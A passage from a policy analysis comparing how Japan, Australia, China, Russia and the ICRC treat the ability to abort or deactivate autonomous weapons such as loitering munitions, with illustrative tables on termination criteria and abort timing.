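| B-2: Operators' understanding | Operators can learn the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, and "improve" it after noticing a malfunction |
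| B-3: Fairness | Bias stays within acceptable limits |
| B-4: Transparency | Records of data, methods and algorithms allow later checks |
| B-5: Reliability | Tests use several measures and data that simulate real operations |
| B-6: Safety | A safety mechanism reduces the risk of malfunctions and serious accidents |
| B-7: Lawful operation | Measures prevent breaches of law and internal rules during use |

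The guidelines reproduce the Political Declaration's words "disengaging or deactivating" but do not include them in the requirements or review questions, although the ministry wrote the guidelines partly to put such commitments into practice. By December 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

B-6, the safety requirement, is probably the closest counterpart to the Pentagon's "governable" principle. The technical requirements follow roughly the same order as the five American principles, and safety appears in the place of "governable". An abort command would count as a safety mechanism, but so would software that discards uncertain detections before the weapon acts on them, so a project could pass B-6 without giving anyone a way to stop the weapon.

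The provision on malfunctions, B-2, seems to be about repair. Its explanation in the appendix concerns faults that operators discover once a system is in use, and the suggested tool detects "drift", a growing difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it now encounters. For B-6, the appendix suggests a tool that identifies unusual data. Both tools come from a toolkit the Pentagon published. They could warn a crew that a munition's camera is recording something unfamiliar, but the crew would still need a way to call off the attack. The English text is a provisional translation, so the word "improve" may not be exact.

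B-1 gives reviewers better grounds for requiring an abort command. If a loitering munition will circle for hours, they could reasonably decide that the "appropriate" time for an operator's control includes the flight. A-1 also supports requiring an abort command, because its review question covers precautions from the selection of a target to "the execution of the attack", the period in which Article 57(2)(b) may require someone to cancel or suspend the attack. But the reviewers would have to draw these conclusions themselves, and a different panel could accept a small search area instead of an abort command.

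### What Japan says it will not develop

Japan rules out developing weapons whose use international or domestic law forbids, and lethal autonomous weapons that "operate completely without human involvement". In a May 2024 working paper for the UN, it also said that other countries should not be allowed to develop or use such weapons.

The word "completely" makes the second group very small. If a commander chooses the search area and orders the launch, even a munition with no radio link would probably fall outside the ban, and could also fall outside Britain's promise not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons.

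Reviewers must ask whether the concept allows "an appropriate level of human judgment to intervene", which may be a stricter test than the ban. If "intervene" means stepping in during an attack, a munition that operators cannot contact after launch would fail. If it means only that human judgement plays some part in the weapon's use, the commander's decisions before launch could be enough. The ministry could still settle this, since it describes A-2 as its current policy and will consider revising it as international talks continue.

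In September 2026 Japan's defence ministry published an analysis of the fighting between the United States, Israel and Iran, and concluded that Japan must not fall behind the pace of American decision-making. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), an official warned that the two countries would find it hard to cooperate if Japan could not keep up. The ministry still wants to maintain human involvement while making maximum use of AI. According to Jiji Press' report of the same title, the conclusions will feed into a revision of Japan's three main security documents, planned for the end of 2026. The phrase "human involvement" is so loose that it will do little to protect operators' time to intervene if faster decisions reduce it.

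### Australia's *Method for Ethical AI in Defence*

*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the best-known Australian text on military AI ethics, is a research report on a workshop that 104 people from 45 organisations attended in Canberra in 2019. Participants used an online platform to propose 84 hypotheses, attach evidence for or against them and vote. The organisers kept the hypotheses with enough support and evidence, consulted defence officials and grouped the results under five questions: who is responsible for AI, how people control it, how they can trust it, how they can use it lawfully, and how they record its actions.

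The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent an official position of Australia's Department of Defence. When the department released it in February 2021, it presented the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy (Department of Defence 2021). The findings have still had some influence. Devitt and Copeland (2021) write in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* that industry had adopted the method and that Australia was trying it out with allies. They also quote Stanley-Lockman's judgment that the method was the clearest statement of ethical AI for defence among America's Indo-Pacific allies.

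The method has three tools. Developers complete a checklist and a risk matrix, which names a person responsible for each risk. For larger and riskier projects, contractors also write a legal and ethical assurance plan, which can inform the legal review of a new weapon. A contractor could use any of these tools to record who can stop a system and how, but neither the checklist nor the matrix has an entry for this. The main text has no general requirement for an off switch, and it leaves the question of how to manage AI malfunctions to future research.

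The main text does contain an example of a weapon that stops itself. Jason Scholz, one of its authors, had helped develop the idea of "MinAI", a minimal ethical AI that prevents clearly forbidden attacks but does not choose targets. It might recognise a red cross on a roof and divert a missile, or keep an anti-aircraft missile from hitting a passenger plane. Devitt and colleagues suggest that militaries could add it to existing conventional weapons. This would help most with the weapons that are hardest for people to stop, such as a missile seconds from impact.

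An enemy could exploit MinAI by painting red crosses on ammunition trucks. The report acknowledges that some fighters already misuse protected emblems, and treats falsifying symbols to fool an AI as perfidy, the war crime of abusing legal protection to gain an advantage. MinAI also prevents only the mistakes its designers anticipated, so it would protect a marked hospital but not a weather radar.

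Workshop participants were wary of relying on people to intervene. The report notes that human intervention can be counterproductive in fast-moving situations, and that complex machines can confuse people even when they have plenty of time. It concludes that people need to know when they can trust a system and when they must intervene, and that only experiments and real use will show what information they need to judge this.

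### The system of control

In March 2019 Australia submitted a paper on its "system of control" to the UN expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva, as part of its argument that existing law is enough and that a ban would be premature. Australia's Permanent Mission in Geneva had said in an earlier statement, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, that "uncontrolled or unpredictable systems have no military utility". Commanders do want weapons they can control and predict, but a weapon can be predictable enough to be useful and still be impossible to recall.

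Sanders (2024), in *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict*, uses a soldier's rifle to explain how human control comes from several steps together. The government decides to buy the rifle, engineers test it, lawyers review it, instructors train the soldier, and commanders set rules on when to fire. By the same reasoning, Sanders writes, an autonomous weapon could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it, provided that the earlier controls were good enough.

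Stopping is therefore optional in this approach and has no stage of its own. The table lists Australia's nine stages with questions that could arise at each for a loitering munition. The questions are illustrative and do not come from the Australian paper.

| Stage | A question about stopping |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal and policy framework | Must weapons of this kind have an abort command? |
| 2. Design and development | Will it have a radio link, a timer or both? |
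| 3. Testing, evaluation and review | How late can it still abort, and how often does it succeed? |
| 4. Acceptance, training and certification | Can crews use the command under pressure? |
| 5. Pre-deployment selection | Does this mission need a weapon that crews can recall? |
| 6. Weapon use parameters | When and where must the search end? |
| 7. Pre-deployment certification and training | Have crews practised with the link jammed? |
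| 8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force | Who may order an abort? |
| 9. After-action evaluation | Did the command work, and should the fleet stay in service? |

Sanders's one example of aborting comes from the legal review of a new weapon. Reviewers might have to decide whether the weapon itself can recognise that something has entered the area its warhead would damage, and abort the strike. As with MinAI, the machine itself stops the attack. Engineers could test this by moving an object into the danger area at different moments and recording how often the weapon aborts, but they could not say whether a 95% abort rate was good enough. Sanders argues that this is a policy decision, and that Australia still has to make such decisions for the system of control to be of practical use.

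Sanders, a former Australian Army legal officer, sees two further risks. Because the system largely describes what a modern military already does, officials could claim to follow it without changing anything. And when many people share responsibility, each may assume someone else has dealt with a problem. An abort command could be missed this way if designers leave it out because they expect commanders to set tight limits, while commanders set loose limits because they assume the crew can abort.

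According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, the research organisation RAND told an inquiry that the Australian Army distinguishes four levels of autonomy. At the third, "autonomic", a human supervises or tasks the machine and remains within its decision loop. At the fourth, "autonomous", a human starts the process and the system then acts independently. These categories are useful for describing how a system works, but they do not specify when the fourth level is acceptable.

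Australia's system of control is not a binding policy, but some of its parts are binding for other reasons. A treaty requires Australia to review the legality of new weapons, and soldiers must obey their rules of engagement. Devitt and Copeland found that Australia had no AI governance framework specifically for defence, and Sanders wrote in April 2024 that it had not yet publicly stated its principles for responsible military AI. It is unclear whether the defence department has since issued a binding policy that covers stopping AI systems.

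### A check during development or one layer among many

Japan's approach has a practical advantage over Australia's because particular officials review projects at set times, and a project that fails the first review ends. If the ministry wanted every long-flying munition to have an abort command, it could add one question to B-1, such as the one the French ethics committee proposed about how late commanders can cancel an attack. Designers would then know about this requirement before spending money on a prototype.

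But a review during development cannot establish whether an abort command will work in a particular war. An enemy may jam the link, or a tired crew may misread the display. Australia's stages continue through training, deployment and the aftermath of an attack, when such problems become apparent. According to Sanders, the final evaluation informs all the earlier stages, so a failed abort could lead to a new design or tighter limits on the next mission.

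Layers of protection work best when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the weapon's own checks, the crew and the limits on the mission would each catch nine out of ten mistaken attacks. If their failures were independent, only one mistake in a thousand would get past all three. But if the designers never thought of weather radars, the weapon may mistake one for an enemy radar, the crew's screen may label it as one, and the commander may have had no reason to exclude it from the search area. All three layers then fail together. An abort command adds the most protection when the crew has another source of information, such as a second drone.

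The two approaches are compatible, and Japan already has parts of both, since it wants future users involved in design and testing from the earliest possible stage. The more serious weakness, which they share, is that neither the Japanese review questions nor the names of the Australian stages specify which weapons must be stoppable. A weapon could therefore pass through every step of either process without anyone deciding whether it must be stoppable.

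### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea hosted the second REAIM summit and has endorsed the Political Declaration, including its loose wording on disengaging or deactivating systems. The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot* lists it with Australia and Japan among the states that accept lethal autonomous weapons unless they are designed to work without "meaningful human intervention". This is a commentator's summary of their positions, and it does not specify whether intervention must be possible after launch.

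Singapore has also endorsed the Declaration, but its own principles for military AI do not include a separate one on stopping a system, as Liivoja's comparison showed. For Singapore, as for Japan, the explicit wording on stopping comes from a text that the United States originally drafted.

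## China's "impossibility of termination" and Russia's view of human control

China has proposed an international ban on autonomous weapons that have five features, one of which is that there is no way to stop them. It described these features in a paper for the UN weapons convention (the CCW) in April 2018 and again in August 2022. A weapon must have all five to be covered, so one with a working off switch would fall outside the ban even if it killed indiscriminately. Russia opposes any new ban, but its papers of 2024 and 2025 call for the ability to deactivate AI weapons.

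### The five characteristics

The April 2018 talks in Geneva drew 84 countries, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). China's delegation announced there that it wanted to negotiate a ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the American think tank CNAS, reports that the delegation meant a ban on use only, so countries could still develop and build the weapons. The law and security site Lawfare pointed out that the position paper China had released a few days earlier did not support such an agreement.

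The 2018 paper used five characteristics to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), the same five became the basic characteristics of "unacceptable" ones:

- Lethality: the weapon carries a large enough charge, or other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: there is no human intervention or control "during the entire process of executing a task".
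- Impossibility of termination: "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation".
- Indiscriminate killing: the weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

The 2018 version of the third characteristic, which Lawfare quotes, was "no way to terminate the device". Terminating a device suggests deactivating it, while terminating an operation, as in the 2022 wording, could mean only disengaging. A drone that its crew could recall but not switch off would have met a strict reading of the 2018 wording but would not meet the 2022 wording. It is unclear whether China intended this difference.

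China suggested in 2022 that states could ban weapons with "all of the five" characteristics, following the example of the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, a 1995 treaty under the CCW. Under this proposal, "acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control and comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), and they "can be suspended by human beings at any time".

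Taken literally, "at any time" is stricter than anything in the American or NATO principles, and a munition that could not be stopped in the last second of its dive would not meet it. But China would let each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, so no outsider would check whether people could suspend them. The paper is also only a proposal and does not bind any country, including China.

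### Two weapons that differ only in an abort function

Suppose an army has two loitering munitions, X and Y. Both circle for hours without human involvement and attack anyone they detect, including farmers and medics. Both also learn to attack kinds of targets their designers never expected. The only difference is that Y's crew can abort its mission by radio.

| Characteristic | Weapon X (no abort function) | Weapon Y (abort function) |
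|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Present | Present |
| Autonomy | Present | Present, as long as the crew does not intervene |
| Impossibility of termination | Present | Absent |
| Indiscriminate killing | Present | Present |
| Evolution | Present | Present |
| Covered by the proposed ban? | Yes | No |

If the crew never sends the abort command, a weapon that can receive one kills the same people as an otherwise identical weapon that can't. A manufacturer could therefore take the second weapon out of China's proposed ban by fitting a receiver, without improving how the weapon chooses targets.

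Y would not fit China's acceptable class either, because it breaks IHL, so it falls between the two classes. So does a very different weapon, a munition that searches a small area of desert for one type of radar, does not learn and has no radio link. The ban would not cover this munition because it lacks several of the five characteristics, but it is not in the acceptable class because nobody can suspend it after launch. The French ethics committee's categories would probably allow it, while China's leave its status open.

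The second and third characteristics also overlap. If "absence of human intervention" means that people *cannot* intervene, then Y is not autonomous in China's sense, and the third characteristic matters only for ways of stopping a system that need no human, such as timers. If it means that people *do not* intervene, then Y is autonomous and escapes the ban only because someone could stop it. In 2022 China invited more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution, but not for termination.

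### What counts as termination

A weapon's operation can end in several ways, and China has not specified which of them count as termination. The table compares each way with China's two tests.

| How the operation ends | Is this a "way to terminate the operation"? | Can people suspend the weapon "at any time"? |
|---|---|---|
| Abort command over a working link | Yes | Almost, except in the final moments of an attack |
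| Abort command over a jammed link | Arguable, since the command exists but does not get through | No, while the jamming lasts |
| Timer set before launch | Arguable, since the operation ends but nobody can end it early | No |
| Running out of fuel | Only on a reading that empties the ban | No |
| Shooting the weapon down | Only on a reading that nearly empties the ban | Not reliably |

Running out of fuel cannot sensibly count as termination. Every drone runs out eventually, so if it did count, no drone would have the third characteristic, "impossibility of termination", and the ban would cover none of them. Treating a shoot-down as termination would raise much the same problem, because an army can in principle destroy almost any weapon.

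It is harder to decide whether a timer counts as a means of termination. Its purpose is to end the mission, and China's wording does not require that a person do the stopping. But if a munition has a nine-hour timer and its crew notices a mistake after 30 minutes, they cannot use the timer to stop it early. The most workable reading is probably that termination means a command that a person can give after launch, because this matches what China requires of acceptable weapons. This reading would also widen the ban a little, since a weapon with only a timer would still have the third characteristic. A government that wanted to keep such a weapon could argue that a timer is enough, and nothing in the 2022 paper would rule that out.

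If the test is whether a stop command would work at a given moment, a weapon would be banned whenever an enemy jammed its communications link and no longer banned when the jamming stopped. A treaty would have to judge the weapon's design instead, which means deciding in advance how reliable the link must be and what the weapon must do without it.

### Is the banned category nearly empty?

Gerald Mako, a researcher on Central Asia at Cambridge, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has drawn a "remarkably narrow line". In his view, requiring all five characteristics excludes a wide range of autonomous weapons from the category, many of which China is developing. Those weapons could still fail to tell civilians from fighters in cluttered surroundings. The category also allows people to supervise a weapon without approving each strike.

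China's programmes made critics suspicious early on. CNAS noted that on the day China's delegation called for a ban in 2018, the Chinese air force released details of a challenge to test fully autonomous drone swarms. The two announcements were compatible, because the ban would not have covered development, and a swarm that commanders could call off would not have had all five characteristics.

It is also hard to see why any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, since commanders could not call it off and it might attack their own troops. IHL already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth characteristic alone would make such a weapon practically impossible to use lawfully. A ban limited to these weapons would therefore add very little to existing law, though it might prevent disputes about whether they are lawful.

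In 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed a different ban. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, it would have outlawed lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. The ban would have covered such a weapon even if it distinguished targets accurately and never learned anything, though governments would still have disputed what "completely" meant.

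China's position is more defensible than its critics usually allow. China wrote that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "include but [are] not limited to" the five, and that states could ban weapons with all of them, but it did not write that every other weapon is acceptable. On this reading, the five mark the clearest cases, on which states might agree first, and weapon Y could still prove unacceptable. The comparison with blinding lasers fits because that protocol also bans a narrow class of weapon and requires precautions with other lasers.

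A narrow ban could also be useful if it came before anyone had built the weapons. *China's position on autonomous weapons* calls the 2018 definition "somewhat narrow", but notes that China was still endorsing a binding treaty when it proposed the definition. But wanting to act early does not explain why the ban should cover only weapons that are also indiscriminate and impossible to terminate.

### China's position in 2025 and 2026

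China seems to have kept the termination criterion without clarifying it. Mako found that China still required all five characteristics in its contributions through the 2025 sessions of the UN expert group, and had submitted no new papers to the group by early 2026. In October 2025 China again supported a binding treaty "when the conditions are mature", which for China means after states agree on what the treaty would cover. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, supports further talks but does not mention termination. It is unclear whether Chinese delegates explained the criterion during the 2026 negotiations.

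China's leaders have spoken about human control in broader terms. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he urged that AI stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the visit led to an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could help one country warn the other about a malfunctioning drone, but somebody would still need a way to stop the drone.

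Xi and Donald Trump met again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him summarising the agreement as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

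This summary is about launching an operation, so even weapon X could comply with it if a commander ordered the launch. Human involvement in "any" military decision might also cover a weapon's choice of target during an attack, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement will work.

Human involvement before an operation can still prevent serious mistakes. *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (陈, 2026), a text from Chinese state television, retells a CNN report about American forces preparing to intercept a merchant ship whose cargo an intelligence report had wrongly identified as nuclear material. Just before they acted, an officer rechecked the report and discovered that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had made the error. China's five characteristics would not apply to that software because it carries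 no lethal payload.

At the Shenzhen talks, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). In China's 2022 paper, human control of an acceptable weapon included the ability to suspend it at any time. If Xi meant human control in that sense, he made a stronger commitment than the one Bessent described, but there is no public evidence that he did.

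### Deactivation in Russia's papers

Russia took up the subject of deactivation gradually. Russia (2018) told the expert group how it would approach a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Its *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021) accepted the need for human control over these weapons, however advanced they were. The paper suggested limits on their tasks, targets, duration and area of use, but did not mention switching them off.

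In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Russia mentioned stopping a weapon in three places, with different degrees of firmness.

| Subject | What Russia wrote | Force |
|---|---|---|
| The control system | It allows an operator or an "upper-level control system" to intervene, "including partial or complete deactivation" | "Should" |
| Means of control | "Timely intervention and deactivation" is one of eight means; others include limits on targets and training for operators | "Can" |
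| Reducing risks | Operators monitor the weapon continuously and can order the "emergency termination of a combat mission" | "Could be effective" |

The first passage is firmer than the Political Declaration, where deactivation is only an example. It also distinguishes switching off the whole weapon from switching off part of it, so an operator might disable target selection and let a drone fly home. However, an "upper-level control system" could be another piece of software, and Russia added that each state should choose its own forms of control. A Russian official could therefore treat deactivation as a design requirement, or omit it and choose other means from the list of eight.

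The 2024 submission also defines lethal autonomous weapons as fully autonomous unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of the operator. Loitering munitions could well count as ordnance, because they explode with their warheads, and the definition would then exclude them. The definition is also hard to reconcile with continuous monitoring by an operator. Russia probably means that the weapon can complete its mission without help, though a person may still intervene.

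In 2025 Russia repeated the three passages almost word for word, but applied them to all weapons and military equipment with AI. This removes the problem with ordnance and makes the wording much broader in scope than China's five characteristics, which concern only lethal autonomous weapons.

### Human control without new rules

Russia supports human control but opposes a treaty, a moratorium and even talks on non-binding "rules of behaviour". It holds that the official who assigns a weapon its mission and orders its use is responsible under existing law, and that each state decides how that official keeps control. Russia also argues that autonomous weapons can make fewer mistakes than tired or frightened people, so restrictions might make attacks less accurate.

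For the same reason, Russia rejects "meaningful human control", a phrase many governments want in a treaty, as a political idea with no basis in law. In 2025 it added "reliability" to the concepts it did not want in the discussion, although "increased reliability" is the first item in its own list of means of control. Since Russia itself recommends greater reliability, it seems to object to other states setting the standard.

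A state can consistently hold that a weapon should have an off switch and that a treaty should not require one. Britain and the United States, like Russia, have preferred to leave such choices to their own ministries. But Russia also opposes a mandatory international procedure for the legal review of autonomous weapons, and points out that states need not publish their reviews. Other countries would have to take Russia's word that a weapon has a working means of deactivation.

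Russia and China also disagree about whether to sort weapons into classes. China's proposal depends on separating unacceptable weapons from acceptable ones, while Russia rejects dividing weapons into "bad" and "good". Russia would treat the lack of an off switch as a reason to examine the weapon's other means of control, not as a reason to ban it.

The war in Ukraine suggests that the ability to intervene does not by itself protect civilians. In the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026), Mako describes Russian drones that operators fly by video over a fibre-optic cable. Jamming cannot cut the link, so an operator can call off an attack even under heavy electronic warfare. These conditions are close to ideal for a stop mechanism, yet Mako writes that Russian forces have used these drones to hunt civilians deliberately. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured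 3,288 in 2025, a 120% rise in casualties from the year before.

These drones have human pilots, so they provide little evidence of how often an autonomous weapon would choose the wrong target. But an abort command protects civilians only from attacks that the operator does not want to carry out. Deliberate attacks on civilians are already war crimes, and under Russia's approach, Russian authorities are mainly responsible for punishing them.

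## The Red Cross recommendation on supervision, intervention and deactivation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to protect and assist people in armed conflict. Since 2021 it has urged governments to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons that would ensure people can supervise these weapons and deactivate them in time. The ICRC would ban some of these weapons even if people could switch them off, and would make deactivation one of several limits on the rest. China's proposed ban, by contrast, would not cover a weapon with a working off switch.

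### Two bans and four kinds of limit

The ICRC first voiced concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011 and began calling for international limits in 2015, but it left open whether those limits should be law, policy or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it came down in favour of law. In its position paper, the ICRC (2021) recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon:

- unpredictable weapons, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
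- weapons that target people.

For all other autonomous weapons, it recommended a combination of limits on:

- the types of target, for example only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars;
- the duration, area and scale of use;
- the situations of use, for example only places without civilians;
- the interaction between people and the weapon, "notably to ensure effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation".

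The ICRC's recommendation is not binding, because the ICRC can propose a treaty but only states can adopt one. The 2021 paper also does not define "effective" or "timely", or specify who must be able to intervene.

An abort command would not exempt a weapon from either ban. A munition that attacks anyone it detects and learns to attack new kinds of target would fall under both, even if its crew could abort its mission by radio. The crew would have little chance of using that command well. The ICRC points out in its December 2025 position paper that a soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may look to a machine's sensors much like one preparing to shoot, and that a person's legal status can change within seconds. It is also hard to judge when to intervene if nobody can predict what a weapon will do next.

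### Why someone might need to intervene

The user of an autonomous weapon chooses only a target profile, a general description such as a type of radar signal, and the weapon strikes whatever matches it. In a June 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) repeated that users will probably not know who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. Someone who fires an ordinary guided missile, by contrast, chooses its target, and so roughly when and where it will strike.

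The user therefore has to judge, when activating the weapon, whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole search area and for as long as it is active. That judgement can become outdated. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it this way, and it may have been returned to its owner by the time the weapon finds it. The risk grows with the length of the mission, the size of the area and the number of strikes.

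If people can intervene, they can correct an outdated judgement before the weapon acts on it. The ICRC's 2025 paper links this ability to the existing duty to cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful, a link the 2021 recommendation did not spell out.

But an operator has to notice that something has changed, and the ICRC warned in 2021 that users might not. This is the main reason for combining deactivation with the other limits. A small area and a short mission make changes less likely and the weapon easier to watch. A military radar is much less likely than a truck to become a civilian object during the mission. If there are no civilians nearby, a mistake the operator misses does less harm.

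People are also bad at supervising machines. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI and the ICRC, concludes that in most situations a human supervisor cannot be the only safeguard. Operators come to trust a reliable machine too much and stop checking it, or they distrust one that gives false alarms and ignore its warnings. In an emergency, they may not understand the situation quickly enough to act. This last problem led to two friendly-fire incidents involving American Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq in 2003. Afterwards their commander asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

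The report also cites Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's formula for how many people it takes to supervise robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Four munitions with one warhead each would need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people, and a swarm of 100 would need 201. No army would staff a swarm of cheap drones this way, and the formula may be too demanding for such swarms. But proponents like autonomous weapons partly because a few people can operate many of them, which makes effective supervision harder.

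### How fast is "timely"?

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) lists three things operators need in order to intervene: awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a radio link or physical controls. For a weapon in flight, this means the crew must notice the problem, decide what to do and transmit a command, and the weapon must respond, all before impact.

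The ICRC gives no figures in seconds, so these are illustrative. A loitering munition takes 20 seconds to dive onto a radar. Stopping the attack takes 15 seconds: 5 for the crew to notice a problem, 6 to decide, 1 to transmit the command, and 3 for the munition to pull up.

| Situation | Seconds until impact | Seconds needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition dives at a weather radar, and the crew has no other munition to watch | 20 | 15 | 5 seconds to spare |
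| The crew is watching four munitions and takes 12 seconds to notice | 20 | 22 | 2 seconds too late |
| As above, but the munition alerts the crew 30 seconds before it dives | 50 | 22 | 28 seconds to spare |
| The target is an enemy radar, but a bus stops beside it 10 seconds before impact | 10 | 15 | 5 seconds too late |

The same abort command can therefore come in time for one crew and too late for another. The third row reflects the 2019 report's suggestion to design weapons so that the operator always gets an alert and has enough time to intervene before an attack begins. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, an article on limits for autonomous weapons, similarly suggests that such systems may have to work "at human speed". The delay has a military disadvantage, because an enemy radar might switch off or move during the 30 seconds.

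An earlier alert would not help in the case of the bus, because the reason to stop arises only after the dive has begun. The crew's time to react starts when the problem becomes visible, which may be long after the weapon selects its target. Only a faster crew, a faster abort or a rule against using the munition near roads would protect the passengers.

Some defensive weapons have to fire too quickly to allow such a delay. A system that protects a tank from incoming missiles would be useless if it waited 30 seconds, but its crew can switch it off beforehand if people are standing nearby. For these weapons, intervention is timely only if it comes before the threat appears. The 2019 report mentions air-defence systems that shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

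Stopping immediately can also be dangerous. The report gives the example of a self-driving car that halts on a busy highway. A munition that aborts its dive still carries a live warhead and must come down somewhere, so its crew also needs a safe place to send it.

### From "absolute minimum" to "maximum extent feasible"

In 2019 the ICRC called supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", though it added that even these were no panacea. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, suggested more flexible wording for a treaty clause. Users would have to be able to supervise a weapon effectively, intervene in a timely manner and, "where appropriate", deactivate it, but only "to the maximum extent feasible".

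The ICRC also recommended that a weapon that does not let a person intervene in time must have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralization, and a back-up that deactivates it once it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was launched. The ICRC borrowed these ideas from treaties on mines and cluster munitions. The submission does not define self-neutralization, which presumably means making a weapon inoperable without destroying it.

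This version is easier for armed forces to accept than an absolute requirement, and it is more concrete than the 2021 version. The fallback timer protects people from a weapon that is still dangerous after its mission, which was the problem with mines. But unlike an abort command, it cannot prevent a mistaken strike that happens before the timer runs out.

The December 2025 paper keeps the qualified duty and the fallback, although its final list of recommendations omits the fallback. Its legal analysis is firmer than that list, because it treats a design that allows timely intervention as necessary for cancelling unlawful attacks. This gives the clause a stronger basis than the 2021 paper's general concern about human control. However, an army could argue that a radio link is not feasible on a munition that must avoid detection, in which case the munition would need only the fallback.

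By August 2026 the ICRC had other priorities. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) comments on draft elements for a treaty and never mentions deactivation. It proposes two substantive additions: a ban on weapons that target people, and a rule limiting all others to targets that are military by nature. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the ICRC's Laurent Gisel stressed the same month that the organisation was not seeking to ban all autonomous weapons, but considered bans on the two most unacceptable categories essential.

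The ICRC has not withdrawn its recommendation on deactivation, since the working paper refers readers to the 2025 paper for what else a treaty needs. It also asks states to keep the draft's specific measures on human judgement and control, so how much the omission matters depends on what those measures require. The ICRC may have thought they covered deactivation well enough, or it may have focused on the gaps it considered worst. Its choice has some logic, because a ban on targeting people does not depend on a crew reacting in time to abort a dive.

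### Is existing law enough?

In 2021 the ICRC acknowledged that some states considered national measures sufficient. Russia and Australia have argued that existing law is enough. This argument has some merit, since the ICRC itself believes that a rigorous legal review of new weapons should already lead to many of the limits it recommends. A state that conducted such reviews might refuse to buy a long-flying munition without an abort command.

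The ICRC replies that states disagree about what existing law requires of a weapon's design, and that a treaty would provide clarity and legal certainty. Interpretations do differ, since Jensen reads the duty to cancel or suspend an attack broadly and Britain reads it narrowly. The ICRC's clause would settle that designers must provide for intervention or a fallback, but governments could still argue about what is feasible.

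The ICRC also worries about a trend away from today's close supervision and towards weapons that cover wider areas for longer. A remote-controlled weapon might need only a software upgrade to start choosing its own targets. A treaty would be easier to agree on while most armies already do roughly what it would require.

### Weapons that nobody can recall

The ICRC's 2019 report distinguishes autonomous weapons from shells and ordinary missiles. Someone who fires a shell or an ordinary missile chooses the specific target, time and place at launch, even if the weapon takes a while to arrive. The user of an autonomous weapon does not, and so has more reason to need a way to stop it after activating it. This distinction partly answers another objection to the recommendation, which is that shells are lawful even though a gunner cannot call them back.

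This answer is convincing for a shell that lands within a minute, but less so for a cruise missile that takes an hour to reach a bridge, because a bus may be crossing when it arrives. The missile differs from a loitering munition in how much its user knows at launch, but both users would benefit from an abort command. The ICRC's better answer is that the fallback in its proposal leaves room for some autonomous weapons that cannot be recalled.

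The history of mines, which the ICRC regards as crude autonomous weapons, suggests caution about the fallback. Nobody can supervise a mine after laying it. In 1996 states agreed on fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines could remain active. A year later, most states decided that such measures were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned them. The ICRC follows that precedent in proposing a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, so it would allow the fallback only for weapons that attack objects.

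### When the enemy jams the link

Armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam a remote-controlled drone, while an autonomous one can continue its attack. Requiring live supervision therefore conflicts with one of the main reasons for buying these weapons, and supervision may fail when the fighting is heaviest.

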